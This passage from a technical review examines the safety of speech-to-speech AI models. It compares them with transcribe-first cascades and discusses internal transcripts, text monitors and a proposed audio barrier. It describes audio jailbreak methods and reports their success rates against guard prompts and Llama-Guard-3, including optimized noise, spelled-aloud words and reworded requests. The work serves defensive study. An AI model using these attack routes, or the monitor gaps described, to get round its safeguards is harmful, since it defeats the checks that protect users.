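Checking the transcript is reasonable when the danger is in the words and the speech recognizer works well for the product's users. A language-tutoring app, for example, needs the audio to correct pronunciation, and a manipulated reply would usually do little damage. A transcript guard would block most plainly spoken harmful requests, and a second check on the reply would catch some of the attacks hidden in the sound.

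A developer should withhold the recording from the answering model when strangers can supply the audio and a manipulated reply could do serious harm, as with a telephone agent that can issue refunds. OpenAI recommends the chained design for work that involves many approvals. Releasing the recording only when its transcript looks safe doesn't solve the problem, because attacks with harmless transcripts would still reach the model.

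The system can still analyze a recording that the answering model never receives. For example, a developer could put SoundGuard in front of a cascade to check the audio for a child's voice or gunfire, while the text model gets only the transcript. Noise could make SoundGuard return the wrong scores but not dangerous instructions, because it can only output scores.

The system could also pass the text model a label from a short fixed list, such as "caller sounds distressed", to restore a little of what the transcript leaves out. An attacker could fake distress to get that label, but this would give them no more influence than typing the same words.

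## Speech models that write text internally

The guards in the previous section check text while an audio-language model answers from the recording. Some speech models also write text as a step toward a spoken answer. In many designs, this text is only the model's reply. If the model also transcribed the user's request, it would seem to contain a cascade.

### Whose words the text records

Moshi, which the research lab Kyutai released in 2024, is a full-duplex model, meaning it can listen and speak at the same time. *RetroThinker* (2026) describes its three parallel streams: the user's audio, Moshi's text and Moshi's audio. Every 80 milliseconds, Moshi predicts the next piece of text and then the matching piece of its voice. Kyutai calls the text stream the "Inner Monologue", and it contains only the words Moshi is speaking, not the user's. Kyutai left out the user's words because transcribing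 them in real time would be difficult and using a separate recognizer would defeat the purpose of a single speech-to-speech model.

The timing of a text stream can change its role. In *FLM-Audio* (2025), the text can run slightly ahead of the model's own speech to guide the voice, or follow the incoming audio as a transcript.

Several models from earlier sections also write only their reply as text. *GLM-4-Voice* (2024) describes a model that writes a text answer to the user's speech and then generates its voice from both the speech and the answer. Mini-Omni and LLaMA-Omni produce text and speech in separate channels, with the speech slightly delayed, according to the survey *On The Landscape of Spoken Language Models* (2025). Writing the reply as text doesn't make a model as careful with spoken requests as with typed ones. When Peng and colleagues gave LLaMA-Omni 246 harmful requests, it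 answered 9.6% harmfully when they were typed and 58.9% when they were spoken. GLM-4-Voice had nearly equal rates (18.7% and 19.5%), although another table in the same paper gives 26.4% for spoken requests.

Other models write down what the user said. *SpeechGPT* (2023) describes 37,969 training examples that each contain, in order, a spoken instruction, the same instruction in writing, a written reply and a spoken reply. The model in *Chain-of-Thought Training for Open E2E Spoken Dialogue Systems* (2025) follows the same order when it runs, transcribing the user's speech, writing a reply and then speaking it.

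Two recent NVIDIA models transcribe the user during a full-duplex conversation. Hu, Ferchichi and colleagues (2026), in *Enabling Streaming User Transcription in Full-Duplex Speech-to-Speech Models*, feed the transcript back into the language model together with the audio and the reply so far. In the model described in *NemotronLabs VoiceChat* (2026), the language model never receives the transcript and answers directly from the encoded audio, so even a correct transcript does not affect the reply.

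### Comparing speech models with matched cascades

A speech model could also transcribe internally without writing out a transcript. Billa tested this by comparing speech models with cascades built on the same language model. He paired Whisper with Llama-3.1-8B to match Ultravox, with Qwen2-7B to match Qwen2-Audio, and with Phi-4-mini to match Phi-4-Multimodal. If the words are enough for a task and the speech model relies on them, the two systems should give the same answers, including the same wrong ones.

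He measured agreement with Cohen's kappa,

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is how often the two systems give the same answer and $p_e$ is how often they would do so by chance. A value of 1 means complete agreement, and 0 means no more than chance. The news and sentiment tests used synthetic voices, and the other two used clips from television shows.

| Speech model and its matched cascade | News topic | Positive or negative review | Emotion | Sarcasm |
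|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ultravox | 0.93 | 0.75 | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| Qwen2-Audio | 0.85 | 0.54 | 0.30 | 0.05 |

For comparison, two cascades that differed only in the size of their Whisper model agreed at 0.93 to 0.98 on the tasks that need only words. Billa concludes that Ultravox is almost indistinguishable from its cascade, which is true on news topics. But on reviews, a kappa of 0.75 means the two systems gave different answers to about one review in eight, if positive and negative answers were equally common. Qwen2-Audio differed more from its cascade on every task. On sarcasm it was barely better than guessing, so its low agreement there doesn't show that it used the voice well.

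On a test of commonsense questions, Ultravox's agreement with a cascade was 0.78 when both used the same language model and 0.65 when the cascade used a different one.

When Ultravox and its matched cascade both got a news topic wrong, they chose the same wrong topic 96% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. In 81% of these shared errors, Whisper had transcribed the story correctly. Most of the shared errors therefore come from the language model that both systems use and provide little evidence about how Ultravox processes sound.

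On film reviews, Gemini 2.0 Flash was 2.0 percentage points more accurate than the strongest cascade in clean audio, but 5.6 points less accurate when babble was as loud as the speech. The cascade used Qwen2.5-7B, so the two systems were not matched. But in Choi and colleagues' home-assistant test, the direct model understood short commands in babble better than a cascade did. Neither experiment measured refusals.

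### Looking for a transcript inside the model

Billa also looked for words inside the models with the logit lens, which converts the numbers at an intermediate layer into the words the model would output if it stopped there. In Ultravox, almost none of these words matched the true transcript in the first half of the layers, but 34% matched at the last layer he tested. For a recording that mentioned the "House of Commons on April 27th 1992", the method recovered "the House of Commons in July". In Qwen2-Audio, at most 23% of the words matched, and the recovered text was in fragments from several languages.

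Billa gave this partial text to a separate copy of Llama-3.1-8B to see whether it could explain Ultravox's answers. The copy's agreement with Ultravox was 0.94 on news topics, but only 0.14 on reviews and 0.25 on commonsense questions. Its accuracy on reviews was 51.3%, compared with 84.2% for Ultravox. A few keywords can identify a topic, but the meaning of a review may depend on a "not" that is missing from the recovered text. Ultravox was clearly using something that couldn't be recovered with the logit lens, which could be a fuller internal transcript or the sound itself.

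In another test, Billa erased selected directions from the models' internal numbers and measured the effect on accuracy. These are the results for Ultravox:

| Erased directions | News topic | Positive or negative review | Commonsense question |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.9% | 86.1% | 70.4% |
| 159 that predict text | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| 159 chosen at random | 78.9% | 84.6% | 58.6% |
| 2 that predict pitch and loudness | 70.0% | 70.4% | 50.8% |

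The second row shows that the model can't work without its text directions, but it doesn't show that Ultravox answers *only* from an internal transcript. Guessing would score about 50% on the reviews, so a score of zero means the model had stopped giving usable answers. Billa applied the erasure while the model was generating its answer as well as while it was listening, which may have removed its ability to write any answer at all.

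The last row suggests that it may not. Removing two directions related to sound did more damage than removing 159 random ones, even on tasks that need only the words. Billa thinks artifacts of the synthetic voices may have made this effect larger. He could also still partly read pitch and loudness from the last layer of both models he examined. Information about the sound therefore stays available throughout the model, even if the model makes little use of it on ordinary recordings.

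### Why resembling a cascade gives no protection

In a cascade, the recording x can affect the answer y only by changing the transcript t:

$$P(y \mid x) = \sum_t P(t \mid x)\,P(y \mid t).$$

In a speech model that writes a transcript and keeps the audio, the recording also appears in the last factor:

$$P(y \mid x) = \sum_t P(t \mid x)\,P(y \mid t, x).$$

*Optimizing Conversational Quality in Spoken Dialogue Systems* (2026) describes this kind of model with formulas that keep the user's audio as an input to both the written reply and the final speech. The model transcribes the audio first, but each word of the reply can still draw on the audio through attention, the mechanism that lets a language model use earlier parts of its input. The first section's bound on harm therefore doesn't apply, because it relies on how the text model responds to t alone. Testing the speech model with typed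 requests can't show how it will respond to t accompanied by a manipulated recording.

High agreement on ordinary speech doesn't solve this. Suppose a model used only the words in 9,999 out of 10,000 recordings but responded to the sound in the other one. It would agree with a cascade almost perfectly, but an attacker would search for recordings like that one.

Phi-4-Multimodal can answer much like a cascade and still be vulnerable to audio attacks. On news topics, Billa found that its agreement with its matched cascade was 0.85, and when both were wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 94% of the time. Yet in Kim and colleagues' experiments, harmless-sounding recordings with optimized noise got harmful answers from the model 85.5% of the time. Neither Kim and colleagues nor Chen and colleagues tried optimized noise on Ultravox, so we don't know whether its closer resemblance to a cascade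 would help it resist these attacks.

The noise can also corrupt the internal transcript. If the recognizer is separate, noise made to attack the answering model changes the transcript only if it also works on the recognizer. When one model does both jobs, an attacker can optimize a single recording to produce both a harmless transcript and a harmful reply. In NemotronLabs VoiceChat, different parts of the system produce the transcript and the reply, but both use the output of one audio encoder. This saves computation and keeps the two synchronized, but noise that changes the encoder's output reaches both.

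### Transcribing first as a safety measure

No published experiment seems to have measured how asking a speech model to transcribe jailbreak audio before answering affects refusals. The closest is probably Ceccatelli and colleagues' test of a prompt that told models to restate unclear requests in English and confirm the user's intent. The prompt reduced harmful answers but more than doubled refusals of harmless requests. The recordings in that test had no optimized noise.

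Other prompts tell the model to inspect the audio without writing it out. *SARSteer* (2025) gives two examples adapted from defenses for image models. One tells the model to check first for harmful spoken instructions, and the other tells it to examine the audio carefully before it follows any instruction. Peng and colleagues tested prompts adapted from the same two defenses, FigStep and AdaShield, on 12 models. They also tested Llama-Guard-3 as a filter on the models' text replies. The table gives average attack success rates:

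| Attack | No defense | FigStep prompt | AdaShield prompt | Llama-Guard-3 on replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain spoken request | 21.5% | 9.2% | 9.4% | 0.4% |
| Edits to the sound, such as speed and noise | 45.4% | 40.9% | 28.4% | 11.2% |
| A harmful word spelled aloud | 88.9% | 80.2% | 60.2% | 72.9% |
| Persuasive wording, up to 40 versions | 90.4% | 74.6% | 57.2% | 82.1% |
| Repeated rewording (AdvWave) | 96.2% | 78.6% | 75.9% | 81.0% |

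Llama-Guard-3, which reads the reply, worked better against plain requests and simple edits to the sound than the AdaShield prompt, which tells the model to be careful. AdaShield did better against Best-of-N, but it lowered accuracy on ordinary questions by up to 6.3 percentage points. The version of AdvWave in this test rewords requests and doesn't optimize noise, so the table doesn't cover the attacks for which a barrier between the sound and the answer would matter most.

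Llama-Guard-3 did surprisingly poorly on spelled words, passing about four fifths of the answers that GPT-4o, the judge in this study, had scored as harmful. It flagged far more in *AUDIOJAILBREAK*, perhaps because it read each reply together with the request there.

### Monitoring the text before the voice

Internal text is more useful for checking what the model is about to say. GLM-4-Voice writes one text token for every two speech tokens. Its speech runs at 12.5 tokens a second, so it writes about six text tokens for each second of speech but speaks only three or four of them in that time. After five seconds of speaking, it would have written roughly nine seconds' worth of text.

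NemotronLabs VoiceChat can write a reply faster than it speaks it, because it produces a piece of text every 80 milliseconds once the reply starts. It could write a ten-second answer in about three seconds. A guard could read the text during that time and stop the voice before the harmful part. To do so, it could use the marker that already tells the speech synthesizer to go silent when the user interrupts. In Moshi, each word of text appears at about the same time as the spoken word, so a guard would need to delay the audio.

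Checking the reply text also protects the user only if the voice follows that text. GLM-4-Voice generates its speech from the user's audio as well as the written answer, so manipulated audio could in principle make the voice depart from the text a guard has approved. NemotronLabs VoiceChat avoids this by giving its synthesizer only the reply text, control markers and a fixed sample of the assistant's voice. The system in *An LLM Is All You Need* (2026) likewise keeps the user's audio out of its speaking stage. In both systems, what the user hears has to pass through the reply text, but manipulated audio can still affect what that text says. NemotronLabs VoiceChat can also call outside tools through a separate channel, which a guard would need to check as well.

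An internal transcript of the user's speech is harder to use for monitoring because it arrives late. Hu and colleagues' model writes each word about 1.2 seconds after the user starts saying it. A last word that takes half a second to say would appear 0.7 seconds after the user finishes, but in their test conversations the model started replying after 0.43 seconds on average. It could therefore begin answering before the transcript included the last word, which may be the most important one. A model may also fail to detect errors in its transcript. Javadi and colleagues had Qwen2-Audio predict whether it could reliably transcribe noisy recordings, and giving it two examples first improved its predictions only modestly.

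### Turning the transcript into a barrier

To get a cascade's protection, a speech model would have to lose access to the audio before it starts its reply. Blocking attention to the audio once the transcript is complete isn't enough, because the model computed its activations for each transcribed word while it could still use the audio. Those activations may carry information about the sound, so a reply that attends to them could still respond to the noise indirectly.

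A real barrier would need these steps:

1. The model finishes the transcript.
2. The system deletes the audio and all the internal numbers computed from it, including those from earlier turns.
3. The model reads the written words again from the beginning, as if someone had typed them.
4. It writes a reply from those words and the text of the earlier conversation.
5. It generates speech from the reply text alone.

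This is a cascade that happens to use the same model for several jobs, and it would have a cascade's weaknesses too.

Rereading a short request takes little computation, so most of the added delay would come from waiting for the transcript. The working system in *RESPOND* (2026) receives words from Microsoft's speech recognizer 250 to 500 milliseconds after the user says them. *X-Talk* (2025) reports that a fast recognizer can make this delay almost independent of the request's length, though the user must also wait for the system to write the first sentence of the reply and turn it into speech. Hu and colleagues found that adding a transcript could delay a model's reply even without a barrier. The delay rose from 257 to 477 milliseconds on one turn-taking test, but only from 410 to 431 on their own set of conversations.

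Transcribing quickly can also reduce accuracy. Hu and colleagues' model got 3.9% of words wrong on clear read speech and 18.4% on recordings of meetings, with an average of 10.2% over eight test sets. At that average rate, if errors were independent, the model would transcribe a 12-word request perfectly only about 27% of the time. A developer could use a slower, more accurate recognizer, but the conversation would feel less natural.

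A strict barrier would also make it harder for the model to react while the user is speaking. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Streaming Full-Duplex End-to-End Spoken Dialogue Systems* (2025) notes that models that transcribe and reply one turn at a time can't produce the overlapping speech common in human conversation. A small separate component could keep listening and send only "start" and "stop" signals. NemotronLabs VoiceChat already falls back on a simple set of rules much like this when it fails to take turns properly. Manipulated audio could make such a component interrupt at the wrong moment, but the component couldn't pass on instructions about what to say.

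The barrier would remove tone of voice from the model's input, but many current models make little use of it. In Billa's tests, the strongest cascade recognized emotions correctly 51.8% of the time, compared with 39.8% for Ultravox, 43.6% for Qwen2-Audio and 51.9% for Gemini. On sarcasm, Gemini scored 68.1% and the cascade 60.0%, so discarding the voice would reduce accuracy more there. The loss should grow as developers train models to respond to how people speak.
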